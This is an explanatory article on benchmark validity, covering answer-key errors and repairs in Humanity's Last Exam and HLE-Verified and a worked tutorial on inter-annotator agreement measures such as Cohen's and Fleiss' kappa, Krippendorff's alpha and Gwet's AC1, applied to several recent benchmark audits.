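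The flagging rule can greatly change how many answers are flagged. Suppose three experts each wrongly reject 5% of correct answers, independently. A rule that needs only one objection will flag 14% of the correct answers, while a rule that needs two will flag less than 1%. Requiring two objections also misses more real errors, since often only one reviewer will notice a mistake. The gap between 18% and 25% therefore consists of questions to which only one expert objected, and that expert may have been right or wrong. Phan and colleagues point out that physicians often disagree about complex cases, but an exam question that divides experts still lacks the "objectively correct, univocal answer" that the reviewers' instructions called for.

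The exam's physics questions have similar problems. For an experiment on model reasoning, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) selected the text-only physics questions with exact-match answers, leaving out simple recall. Close review of the resulting 99 questions found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The researchers later dropped 11 more questions, partly because some were ill-posed or inconsistent. Three of the 11 were about imaginary universes with rules too loose to determine an answer. The sample leans toward hard calculations, so the 16% may not hold for the rest of the physics questions, but differences of expert opinion probably don't explain all of these cases.

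### Separate verdicts in HLE-Verified

Zhai and colleagues tried to repair the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*, published in February 2026. They judged three parts of each item separately:

- The problem is valid if it is consistent and specified well enough for a unique or properly qualified solution. Any assumptions it needs must be stated or standard in the field.
- The answer is valid if it is correct for that problem, including its units, its format and the equivalent forms that should count.
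- The rationale, which is the writer's explanation, is valid if it is sound, consistent and compatible with the answer.

Zhai and colleagues treated the rationale as a source of clues about the problem and its answer. A correct answer can have a bad rationale, and benchmark scores depend only on the problem and the answer. But if the rationale relies on an unstated assumption, the problem may depend on that assumption too.

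In the first stage, outside experts gave a verdict on each part of an item. Several models also attempted each question up to eight times, and software compared their answers with the key. Internal experts weighed both kinds of evidence and kept an item unchanged only if they had positive reason to think its problem and answer were sound, not just because they had found no defect. The standard was this strict because including a bad item was judged more harmful than losing a good one. Of the 2,500 items, 668 passed this stage unchanged.

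In the second stage, two independent teams of outside experts proposed repairs to the remaining items, fixing the problem first, then the solution, then the answer. This order avoids rewriting a question to fit its existing answer. The experts could not change what the question was meant to test. Models could also generate proposals, and internal experts chose or assembled the final version. The process yielded 1,143 revised items and left 689 uncertain.

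Adding the last two figures to get 73% would overstate how much of the exam was wrong. The score gains discussed earlier imply that the problem or answer changed in about 26% of the text-only questions. If the same share held for questions with images, the total would be about 650 items, so roughly 500 of the revisions would have changed only the explanation. Many changes to problems were also small. In computer science, 95% of the defects in problem statements were faults of notation or formatting.

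An "uncertain" label often reflects the limits of the review. The second stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. It left out engineering, the humanities and other subjects, which make up 22% of the exam, or about 550 questions. The reviewers marked items uncertain when a subject had no firm way to check an answer. Even in physics, they left most of the answers that had failed the first stage undecided, and some of those may be correct.

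Most of the defective answers that reviewers found were incorrect. Incorrect answers made up about 70% of answer defects in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine, with the other subjects in between. The rest were incomplete, vague or badly formatted. One medical question described a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The answer key gave the site of the damage as the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem, and the reviewers changed it to the midbrain, where that nerve originates. A rubric that checked only the wording would have missed this error.

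Model accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on items whose problem or answer changed, compared with the full-exam rise described earlier, which averaged 7 to 10 points according to the abstract. Gains this large show that the repairs moved the keys toward the models' answers. This could have happened because the old keys were wrong and the models were right, or because the models' answers were assumed to be correct when the repairs were made.

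### Whether the repairs favor models

Zhai and colleagues call the models' output "auxiliary evidence," give experts the final decision, and do not treat agreement among models as proof. But their published prompts give models a large part in the work. In one prompt, they tell a model to act as a repair expert and supply the correct answer after reading earlier model responses. In another, they tell a model that it is "the final adjudicator" and have it choose among three candidate repairs. In a third, they have a model audit the result.

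Rechecking an answer key because models repeatedly fail to match it could favor models, even if every expert is conscientious. Reviewers would have no similar reason to recheck the key when models share its mistakes, so they would tend to correct the errors that lower models' scores and miss those that raise them. An expert who sees a fluent draft from a model while repairing the key may also follow that draft, for the same reasons that annotators follow a key.

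The scores in *HLE-Verified* contain a pattern that fits this worry. After the repairs, every model did better on the repaired items than on the exam as a whole:

| Model | Full exam after repairs | Repaired items after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 43.3% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.8% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 38.2% | 48.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.8% | 48.2% |
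| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.4% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 29.0% | 43.1% |

The models' scores are also closer together on the repaired items, where about 9 points separate the best from the worst, compared with about 19 on the full exam. Both patterns would follow if the repairs had adopted answers that most models give.

The difficulty filter offers a more innocent explanation. Questions got into the exam only if several models' answers failed to match the key, so an easy question could get in if its key was wrong. Most models would then get it right once the key was corrected. The full exam also still includes the uncertain items, and any wrong keys among them would lower its scores. Both explanations could be partly true, and the scores can't separate them. Experts could do so by solving a sample of the repaired items without seeing the old key or any model's answer.

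One published repair shows how an expert's choice can favor models. The question concerns speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it, and asks for the expected acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original key was "less than 1", because graphics chips can run the two models' calculations differently and get slightly different results. The reviewers changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the theory. That is probably the intended answer, and a model that knows the standard formula would also give it. But the original answer can be true of real hardware, so the defect might equally have been that the question didn't specify theory or practice.

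Zhai and colleagues also report that models became about 2 to 11 points more confident on questions with repaired problem statements, and take this as support for the repairs. Clearer wording would raise confidence, but so would wording that had shifted toward the interpretation the models already tended to produce. A narrower concern is that the researchers work at Alibaba, some of them in the group that makes the Qwen models, and tested Qwen models on the revised benchmark. There is no sign of special treatment in the scores, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking's gains did not stand out from those of the other models.

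The paper reports neither kappa nor any other measure of agreement among its annotators. Agreement could have been measured, because two teams independently proposed repairs to the same items. How often they proposed the same correction would help show how many of the 1,143 revisions were clear-cut and how many were close calls that an internal expert had to settle.

*WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a benchmark of mathematical problems about wireless communication, gives more detail about its reviewers. Five specialists scored 5,205 candidate questions, of which 4,027 were included in the release. Their disagreements clustered near the acceptance cutoff, where they were most likely to affect whether a question was included. In 168 cases, the same specialist scored the same question more than once, and in 74 of them the scores conflicted. The paper concludes that its records "do not establish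 high inter-rater reliability".

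## Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa, step by step

The simplest measure of agreement between two annotators is observed agreement, the share of items on which they chose the same label. If they chose the same label on 85 of 100 questions, observed agreement is 0.85.

That number is hard to interpret alone because annotators can agree without reading the questions. Suppose two annotators each mark a random 95% of questions valid. Both will say "valid" on about 90.25% of the questions (0.95 × 0.95) and "invalid" on about 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), so they will agree on about 90.5%. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, use the same rates to show that 90% agreement can be slightly worse than chance. Benchmark reviewers often have similarly high rates of "valid" labels, since most of the questions they see are sound.

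Chance agreement can be high even when the rates are less lopsided. *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes two observers whose ratings are unrelated but who still agree on 68% of subjects. Chance agreement also depends on the number of labels. Annotators who pick at random, with equal odds, will agree half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. A pass-or-fail rubric can therefore produce higher observed agreement than a three-grade rubric even if the annotators are no more careful.

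### Cohen's kappa for two annotators

The psychologist Jacob Cohen published a correction for chance agreement in 1960:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement that the annotators reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached. Suppose annotators A and B judge 100 questions:

| | B says valid | B says invalid | Total |
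|---|---|---|---|
| A says valid | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A says invalid | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 15 = 85 questions, so observed agreement is 0.85.

Chance agreement comes from the totals. A says "valid" 80% of the time and B 75% of the time. If each kept to that rate but ignored the questions, both would say "valid" on 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of them and "invalid" on 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.65, and

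kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.20 / 0.35 = 0.57

Counting disagreements gives the same answer. At these rates, chance alone would produce 35 disagreements, and A and B had 15, so kappa is 1 − 15/35 = 0.57. This form also works when some disagreements are worse than others.

Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that. If two annotators each accept half the questions but disagree on every one, kappa is −1.

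A chance agreement of 0.65 is a baseline, the agreement we would expect if A's and B's labels had nothing to do with the questions. It does not mean that they guessed on 65 questions. They may have read all 100 carefully and accepted most of them for good reasons. Artstein and Poesio note that critics have often attacked the independence assumption behind this baseline. One consequence of the assumption is that a rare label can lower kappa even when annotators almost always agree.

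An older coefficient, S, uses a simpler baseline than Cohen's kappa, assuming that random annotators would use every label equally often. With two labels, chance agreement is then 0.5, and A and B would score (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70. If the rubric's designer added a third label, "doubtful", and nobody used it, chance agreement would fall to one third and S would rise to 0.78, even though the annotations were the same. Kappa avoids this because an unused label adds nothing to chance agreement.

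### Fleiss' kappa for more than two annotators

Cohen's kappa requires the same two annotators to label every item. Large annotation projects often work differently. YourBench's developers, for example, gave different questions to different sets of three annotators. In 1971 the biostatistician Joseph Fleiss proposed a coefficient that suits this design. It requires the same number of labels for every item, but the labels can come from different people.

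Three annotators can partly agree on an item, so Fleiss counted pairs. Three labels make three pairs. If all three labels match, every pair agrees and the item's agreement is 1. If they split two to one, only one pair agrees and the item's agreement is 1/3. In general, if v of an item's n labels are "valid" and w are "invalid",

item agreement = [v(v − 1) + w(w − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose three annotators judge each of ten questions:

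| Number of questions | "Valid" labels on each | "Invalid" labels on each | Agreement on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Observed agreement is the average over the ten questions, (7 × 1 + 3 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.80. It is higher than the share of unanimous questions, 70%, because a split question still has a pair of annotators who agree.

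For chance agreement, Fleiss pooled all the labels, since the table doesn't record who gave which. The annotators gave 6 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 23 "valid" labels out of 30, and 7 "invalid" ones. Two labels drawn at random at those rates would match with probability (23/30)² + (7/30)² = 0.642. Then

Fleiss' kappa = (0.80 − 0.642) / (1 − 0.642) = 0.44

### Why two annotators can have two different kappas

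With two labels per item, Fleiss' formula gives Scott's pi, which William Scott published in 1955, rather than Cohen's kappa. Pi has the same form as Cohen's kappa but uses one pooled rate for each label instead of each annotator's own rate. Artstein and Poesio call Fleiss' choice of name unfortunate and blame it for much of the later confusion. They add that "kappa" has usually meant Fleiss' version in computational linguistics.

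The difference is tiny for A and B. Together they gave 155 "valid" labels out of 200, a pooled rate of 0.775, so chance agreement is 0.775² + 0.225² = 0.651 instead of 0.650. Pi is 0.570 and Cohen's kappa is 0.571.

The gap between Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi grows when one annotator is much stricter than the other. Suppose a lenient annotator accepts 90 of 100 questions, and a strict one accepts 60 of those 90 and rejects everything else. They agree on the 60 questions that both accept and the 10 that both reject, so observed agreement is 0.70. Cohen's kappa uses their separate acceptance rates, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 and kappa is 0.29. Scott's pi uses the pooled rate of 0.75, so chance agreement is 0.625 and pi is 0.20.

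With two labels, pi's chance agreement exceeds Cohen's by half the square of the gap between the annotators' rates, here 0.3² / 2 = 0.045. Pi therefore can't exceed Cohen's kappa, and they are equal only when both annotators use the labels at the same rates.

Some statisticians object that Cohen's kappa rewards annotators for having different standards, since for a fixed observed agreement it rises as their acceptance rates move apart. Artstein and Poesio reply that observed agreement isn't fixed, because it comes from the same labels as the rates. For example, the lenient and strict annotators could have agreed on at most 70 questions, given how many each accepted. Artstein and Poesio think the choice of coefficient depends on what "chance" should mean. Cohen's estimates chance agreement between the two people who did the labeling, while Scott's and Fleiss' estimate it between any two annotators.

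The second meaning seems more relevant for a rubric that other people will reuse, because a difference in strictness is a sign that the rubric leaves too much open. No single coefficient can show that difference, but the table of labels does, and it takes only four numbers for two annotators.

### Ordered grades and missing labels

Both kappas treat all disagreements as equally serious. This suits labels with no order, such as "ambiguous question" and "wrong answer". It works less well for PubHealthBench's grades of "good", "acceptable" and "invalid", because confusing "good" with "acceptable" is a smaller mistake than confusing "good" with "invalid".

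Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, gives each kind of disagreement a weight. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers each grade 60 questions "good", 30 "acceptable" and 10 "invalid", and agree on 72 of the 100. Ordinary kappa is 0.48. With a weight of 0.5 for neighboring grades and 1 for "good" versus "invalid", the weighted disagreement expected by chance is 0.33. If all 28 disagreements are between neighboring grades, the observed weighted disagreement is 0.14 and weighted kappa is 1 − 0.14/0.33 = 0.58. If eight of the 28 are between "good" and "invalid", the observed weighted disagreement is 0.18 and weighted kappa falls to 0.45.

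Choosing the weights is a matter of judgment, and the choice can change the result a good deal. Another common scheme squares the distance between grades, so that neighboring grades get a weight of 0.25. The reviewers whose disagreements were all between neighboring grades would then score 0.69 instead of 0.58. A paper that reports weighted kappa therefore needs to report its weights. If the designers will keep both "good" and "acceptable" questions, only the line between "acceptable" and "invalid" affects the benchmark, so it is simpler to merge the top two grades and compute ordinary kappa.

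Krippendorff's alpha handles ordered grades, missing labels and any number of annotators. It is also 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it uses a distance between labels instead of weights. Ingimundarson and colleagues used it in their Icelandic audit.

Missing labels are a problem for Fleiss' kappa because it requires the same number of labels on every item. Suppose one annotator in the ten-question example skipped one of the six unanimously valid questions. To use Fleiss' kappa, the researchers would have to drop that question and its two remaining labels, which would give 0.42. Krippendorff's alpha keeps those two labels and comes to 0.45. It leaves out only items with a single label, because there is no second label to compare it with.

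When no labels are missing and the labels have no order, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters* (2024) gives the exact relation:

alpha = Fleiss' kappa + (1 − Fleiss' kappa) / total number of labels

With all 30 labels in place, that raises the example's value from 0.44 to 0.46. The relation shows that alpha stays close to Scott's pi. For the lenient and strict annotators, alpha is 0.20, like pi, while Cohen's kappa is 0.29. However, *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a recent guide to choosing among these coefficients, equates alpha with Cohen's kappa for two annotators and complete, unordered labels.

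### Sampling error

Annotators usually check only a sample of a benchmark's questions, and another sample would give a different kappa. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the sampling were repeated many times and a 95% interval computed each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true kappa.

Kappa is less precise than the observed agreement it comes from. For A and B, the standard error of observed agreement is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.036. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by 0.35, which raises the standard error to about 0.10. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, derived a better formula that also allows for uncertainty in the annotators' label rates and gives 0.098. It replaced Cohen's own formula, which overestimated the standard error, by about 15% in one of their examples. The 95% interval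 for kappa is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.38 to 0.76.

The width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. If A and B kept the same pattern of labels, the intervals would be:

| Questions labeled | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.57 | 0.19 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.30 to 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.76 |
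| 400 | 0.57 | 0.48 to 0.67 |
| 1,500 | 0.57 | 0.52 to 0.62 |

Benchmark papers often report kappas computed on 25 to 150 items. With 50 items, a rise in kappa from 0.50 to 0.65 after a rubric rewrite would be little evidence that the new rubric was better.

For Fleiss' kappa, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends a bootstrap confidence interval rather than one from a large-sample formula, and points to a script by Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*. A bootstrap draws items at random from the sample, putting each one back, until it has a new sample of the original size. It then recalculates kappa, repeats this thousands of times, and typically takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. It has to draw each item with all its labels, because the labels on one item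 are related.

In the ten-question example, such an interval would be extremely wide, so ten questions are too few to evaluate a rubric. Only one question was unanimously invalid, and about 35% of bootstrap samples (0.9¹⁰) would leave it out. Replacing it with another unanimously valid question would keep observed agreement at 0.80 but raise chance agreement to 0.769, which would lower kappa from 0.44 to 0.13.

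Perfect agreement on a small sample makes kappa look more certain than it is. If two annotators agree on all 25 items, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and every bootstrap sample with more than one label in it gives a kappa of 1, so the confidence interval shrinks to a point. Yet annotators who disagreed on 11% of all items would have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all 25 drawn at random. It is more informative to report that 25 items without a disagreement are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 11%.

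These intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of items, assuming a random sample, but not from the choice of annotators. Two colleagues who wrote the rubric together might label 1,500 questions with high agreement and get a narrow interval, while two strangers using the same rubric might agree much less.

### The agreement figures in MIRROR

MIRROR is a benchmark that tests whether language models know what they are good at and act on it, for example by asking for help with tasks they are likely to fail. Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, reports that five raters independently labeled 600 items without seeing one another's labels or the automated ones, if "blinded" has its usual meaning. These are the results:

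| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Items with the same label from all five raters | 85.5% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.851 |
| Observed agreement, by pair of raters | 89.7% to 96.3% |
| Cohen's kappa, by pair of raters | 0.765 to 0.916 |

The figures 85.5% and 0.851 are close by coincidence, because the first is a share of items and the second is a chance-corrected average over pairs.

Some of what the paper leaves out can be worked out from these numbers. Rearranging Cohen's formula gives

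chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

If the pair with the lowest observed agreement also had the lowest kappa, its chance agreement was (0.897 − 0.765) / (1 − 0.765) = 0.56. The highest agreement and highest kappa, paired the same way, also give 0.56. If there were only two labels, the raters used one of them about two-thirds of the time. Five raters labeling at random at that rate would be unanimous on about 14% of items. Putting 0.56 into Fleiss' formula gives an average observed agreement of about 0.93, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the 87 split items had a single dissenter.

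Wang reports no confidence interval, but with 600 items the sampling error should be small. If the items were a random sample, a rough calculation puts it at about 0.03 either way for Fleiss' kappa. The figures therefore support the fairly strong reliability claim that these five people labeled these items in much the same way, and far more consistently than chance would explain.

How far that claim extends depends on who the raters were. The paper names one author, and its checklist attributes the human audit to "the authors" without describing the five raters or their training. If the raters had worked on the benchmark together, their agreement would be weak evidence of how outsiders would apply the labels. The gap between pairwise kappas of 0.765 and 0.916 also looks too large for sampling error alone, and the full list of ten would show whether one rater accounts for the low values.

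A reader would also need to know what the labels were and how often the raters used each one in each part of the benchmark. A related audit, in which one person checked 420 automated labels, drew its items from six experiments. If the 600 items were a similar mixture, a single kappa could hide weak agreement within each experiment. Suppose each rater independently marks a random 95% of the items in one experiment "correct" and a random 5% in another. Kappa would be about zero within each experiment. But if the experiments were the same size, combining them would give observed agreement of 0.905, chance agreement of 0.50 and a kappa of 0.81. The high kappa would come entirely from the difference in label rates between the experiments. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but separate kappas for each experiment would show whether it did.

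The 420-item audit reports results by experiment, but it measures agreement between a person and software, not between people. Three experiments had kappas of 1.000, on samples of 50, 25 and 25 items. Another had a kappa of 0.701 on 50 items, and a rough calculation suggests the true value could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9.

The largest open question is whether the five raters checked the benchmark's answer keys. Language models wrote the 5,000 questions in its main question bank, and a question was kept if at least two of three other models chose the same answer. Wang acknowledges that this process can leave wrong answers in place. For a separate set of 597 tasks, the planned check of answers by several models was unfinished when the paper came out. A second model did review the domain labels and components of 297 of those tasks and flagged 54 (18%) for human review. Some of those flags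 may be false alarms, but we can't tell how many from a kappa of 0.851 unless the raters judged those same tasks and we know what they were asked to decide.

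## Why kappa can be low when annotators almost always agree

Two annotators can agree on more than 90% of items and still have a kappa near zero if one label is far more common than the other. Benchmark checks are prone to this problem because most items are already sound when annotators validate them. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described the problem in 1990, and statisticians still disagree about whether a low kappa in such cases is a flaw in the formula or an accurate measure of the annotators' reliability.

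### The prevalence problem in 100 items

Suppose annotators A and B check 100 items:

| | B says valid | B says invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says valid | 92 | 4 | 96 |
| A says invalid | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Observed agreement is 0.93, and chance agreement is 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.914. That gives

kappa = (0.93 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914) = 0.016 / 0.086 = 0.19

The pair in the previous section's example agreed on only 85 of 100 questions, but their kappa was 0.57 because chance would have produced more than twice as many disagreements as they had. Here, chance would produce 8.6 disagreements, only slightly more than the seven A and B had.

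Kappa is also very unstable here. If A and B had both accepted the one item they both rejected, observed agreement would still be 0.93, but kappa would drop to −0.04. For the actual ratings, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of −0.19 to 0.56, and even that interval is rough because it depends on a single shared rejection.

Real data can be more extreme. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.027. On five others, every rater gave the same rating to every extract. Chance agreement was therefore 1, and kappa could not be calculated because the formula divides zero by zero.

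### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, that stays high in such cases. It has the same form as kappa, but chance agreement is calculated differently. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) assumes that annotators guess on some items and classify the rest correctly, so chance agreement should include only the items where at least one annotator guessed and the labels happened to match.

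Gwet estimates this in two steps. A guess is treated as a fair coin flip, so it matches the other annotator's label half the time. Nobody knows how many items involved a guess, so Gwet approximates their share by 4p(1 − p), where p is the pooled rate of "valid" labels. This quantity is 1 when the labels are evenly split, as coin flips would make them, and 0 when everyone always uses the same label. Multiplying it by one half gives

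chance agreement for AC1 = 2p(1 − p)

A and B gave 191 "valid" labels out of 200, so p is 0.955 and chance agreement is 2 × 0.955 × 0.045 = 0.086. Then

AC1 = (0.93 − 0.086) / (1 − 0.086) = 0.92

The two baselines, 0.914 for kappa and 0.086 for AC1, add up to 1 after rounding. Vach and Gerke (2023) explain why in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. AC1's baseline, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that two annotators *disagree* if they label independently and both use "valid" at rate p. If the labels become more unbalanced while observed agreement stays the same, kappa therefore falls and AC1 rises.

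AC1 has become popular anyway. Vach and Gerke count 3 citations of Gwet's 2008 paper in 2010 and 160 in 2021. They attribute the increase partly to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), a paper Gwet co-authored that compares the two coefficients on psychiatric diagnoses.

### Two benchmark audits that relied on AC1

*KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) presents three Korean benchmarks for models that take spoken input, two adapted from English and one made from Korean recordings. Four bilingual annotators who had not helped build the benchmarks audited 360 of the released items, with two working independently on each. They judged whether an item could be answered without ambiguity and, for the two adapted benchmarks, whether it sounded natural.

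On answerability, the annotators agreed on 92.1% of items across the three benchmarks. AC1 was 0.913 and Cohen's kappa was 0.147. Kim and colleagues published percentages instead of the table of labels, but the counts can be worked out from them:

| | Answerability | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Items with two labels | 353 | 234 |
| Both annotators approved | 322 | 198 |
| The annotators split | 28 | 25 |
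| Both annotators objected | 3 | 11 |
| Observed agreement | 92.1% | 89.3% |
| AC1 | 0.913 | 0.870 |
| Kappa | 0.147 | about 0.41 |

Kim and colleagues reported only AC1 for naturalness, so the kappa for that criterion is a reconstruction. It is strictly Scott's pi, and Cohen's kappa could be slightly higher. AC1 is higher for answerability, where the annotators agreed more often, but kappa is higher for naturalness, where they objected to the same items more often.

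If the kappa of 0.147 comes from one table that pools all the pairs, 23 of the 28 splits must have had the annotator in one particular column objecting and the one in the other approving. The annotators in the first column would then have been much stricter, which the percentages don't show.

The second audit concerns CondMedQA, a set of 100 medical questions whose answers depend on a detail about the patient. For example, doxycycline is the usual antibiotic for Lyme disease, but the reference answer for a pregnant patient is amoxicillin. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the candidate questions, and the research team checked them against medical references. Parekh, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering*, then had three annotators with medical expertise review 30 of them:

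| Criterion | Scale | All three agreed | Pairs agreed | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on the patient's condition | Yes or no | 96.7% | 97.8% | AC1 0.96 |
| The reference answer is accurate | Correct, incorrect or uncertain | 66.7% | 77.8% | AC1 0.67 |
| Overall quality | 1 to 5 | 56.7% | 71.1% | AC2 0.60 |

AC2 is Gwet's version for ordered grades. Parekh and colleagues chose these coefficients because they consider kappa and Krippendorff's alpha unreliable when labels are very lopsided. The percentages in the first row mean that the annotators split two to one on only one question. If the dissenting label was the only "no" out of 90, Fleiss' kappa would be about −0.01 despite the near-total agreement. But AC1 would then be 0.98, not the reported 0.96, so the actual mix of labels may have been different. The published agreement table doesn't include that mix.

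The fall to 0.67 is harder to attribute to a formula. The experts split two to one on ten of the 30 reference answers, even though these questions had already passed a check of their answers. Some of those splits may be between "correct" and "uncertain", which is less serious than a split between "correct" and "incorrect". Still, a reader who saw only the 0.96 would not know that the experts disagreed on a third of the sample.

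High agreement on the first criterion doesn't prove that the questions meet it, either. One published example asks which antidepressant is contraindicated in patients with bulimia. The reference answer is bupropion, and sertraline is listed as the answer when the condition is removed. But without "in patients with bulimia", the question still asks which antidepressant is contraindicated, and sertraline does not answer that.

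### Is the low kappa an artifact?

Kim and colleagues call their kappa of 0.147 "a known artifact of chance correction" and not evidence of unreliable annotation. There is a good argument for this view, because kappa depends on both the annotators' skill and the share of bad items, which are separate things.

Gwet's equations make the point precisely. Suppose each annotator classifies 95% of sound items and 95% of defective items correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 90.5% of items however many are defective, but the coefficients change:

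| Defective items | Kappa | AC1 | Rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 68% |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 16% |

The annotators are equally good in every row, so the kappa of 0.14 in the last row would be a misleading measure of their ability. But the last column shows that their labels are less useful in that row. When only 1% of items are defective, five out of six rejections are wrong, so a designer who deleted every rejected item would mostly be deleting good ones. Kappa falls as the labels become less useful, while AC1 rises slightly.

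Vach and Gerke argue that any reasonable measure of agreement must account for prevalence, because high agreement is easier to reach when one label dominates. In their example, two raters each call 90% of cases positive and never agree on a negative one. The raters agree on 80% of cases, the lowest figure possible at those rates, which gives a kappa of −0.11 but an AC1 of 0.76.

AC1 can be high even if the annotators don't read the questions. In the previous section's example, two annotators each mark a random 95% of questions valid, which gives a kappa of zero but an AC1 of 0.90.

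This result comes from Gwet's assumption that an annotator who guesses is equally likely to pick either label. Under that assumption, lopsided labels suggest that annotators rarely guessed. In a benchmark review, they could just as easily mean that annotators guessed all the time, because an annotator who is tired or unsure will usually click "valid". Kappa corrects for chance agreement on every item, which is too large a correction when annotators read carefully. Neither coefficient distinguishes careful approval from automatic approval.

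It helps to calculate agreement separately for each label. For "invalid", this is twice the number of items that both annotators rejected, divided by the total number of rejections. A and B rejected one item together, and made 4 + 5 = 9 rejections in all:

agreement on "invalid" = 2 × 1 / 9 = 0.22

agreement on "valid" = 2 × 92 / (96 + 95) = 0.96

So when one annotator rejected an item, the other usually accepted it. In the Korean audit, agreement was 0.18 on "not answerable" and 0.47 on "not natural". Gwet's 2008 paper has an even clearer case, in which two raters agree on 94% of 125 participants but Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet presents this as a paradox because one would expect such raters to be reliable, and AC1 is 0.94. But one rater or the other put seven participants in the rarer category, and they did not agree on any of them.

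*Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) reasonably treats agreement on one label as a separate question from overall agreement, and one that a summary coefficient isn't meant to answer. But in a benchmark check, agreement on one label is usually the main question, because designers ask annotators to review items in order to find the bad ones.

A and B's labels don't show who was right about the disputed items. If every rejection was correct, B found five defects and A caught one of them, which suggests that A catches about a fifth of all defects. Since A found four, the total would be around 20. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the annotators worked independently and that all defects were equally easy to find. If only the shared rejection was correct, there was one defect. Labels with 93% agreement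 and an AC1 of 0.92 are therefore compatible with a defect rate of 1% or of 20%.

The same uncertainty affects the Korean audit. Kim and colleagues counted an item as answerable only if both annotators approved it, and they describe the resulting 91.2% as a lower bound. If only the three shared objections were right, the true figure would be 99.2%. A range of 91% to 99% is good enough for judging the benchmarks as a whole, and kappa has little bearing on it. But 91.2% is a lower bound only if the annotators never both approved a bad item, and people who seldom object to the same items may well have missed some of the same ones. The recorded reasons for objecting suggest that many of the 28 items the annotators split on had real problems, since 20 of the 32 reasons were specific and half of those were translation errors.

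Calling the low kappa an artifact is therefore only partly right. The low kappa doesn't show that the annotators were careless, but it does mean that the audit offers little evidence that they could recognize an unanswerable item. An AC1 of 0.913 doesn't provide that evidence. Vach and Gerke go further and regard pressure on researchers to replace kappa with AC1, and then to describe the result with kappa's vocabulary, as an attempt at "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

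### Verbal thresholds

That vocabulary comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). In its example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patients' records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients. To discuss the kappas, Landis and Koch labeled each range of values, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for that one example.

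Other writers have since changed the words. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* reproduces a version by the statistician Douglas Altman and prefers it, partly because "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true. In 2012, McHugh proposed a stricter scale for health research and clinical laboratories, and argued that any kappa below 0.60 is inadequate. The same value can sound quite different on the three scales:

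| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | McHugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Slight | Poor | None |
| 0.35 | Fair | Fair | Minimal |
| 0.50 | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| 0.70 | Substantial | Good | Moderate |
| 0.85 | Almost perfect | Very good | Strong |

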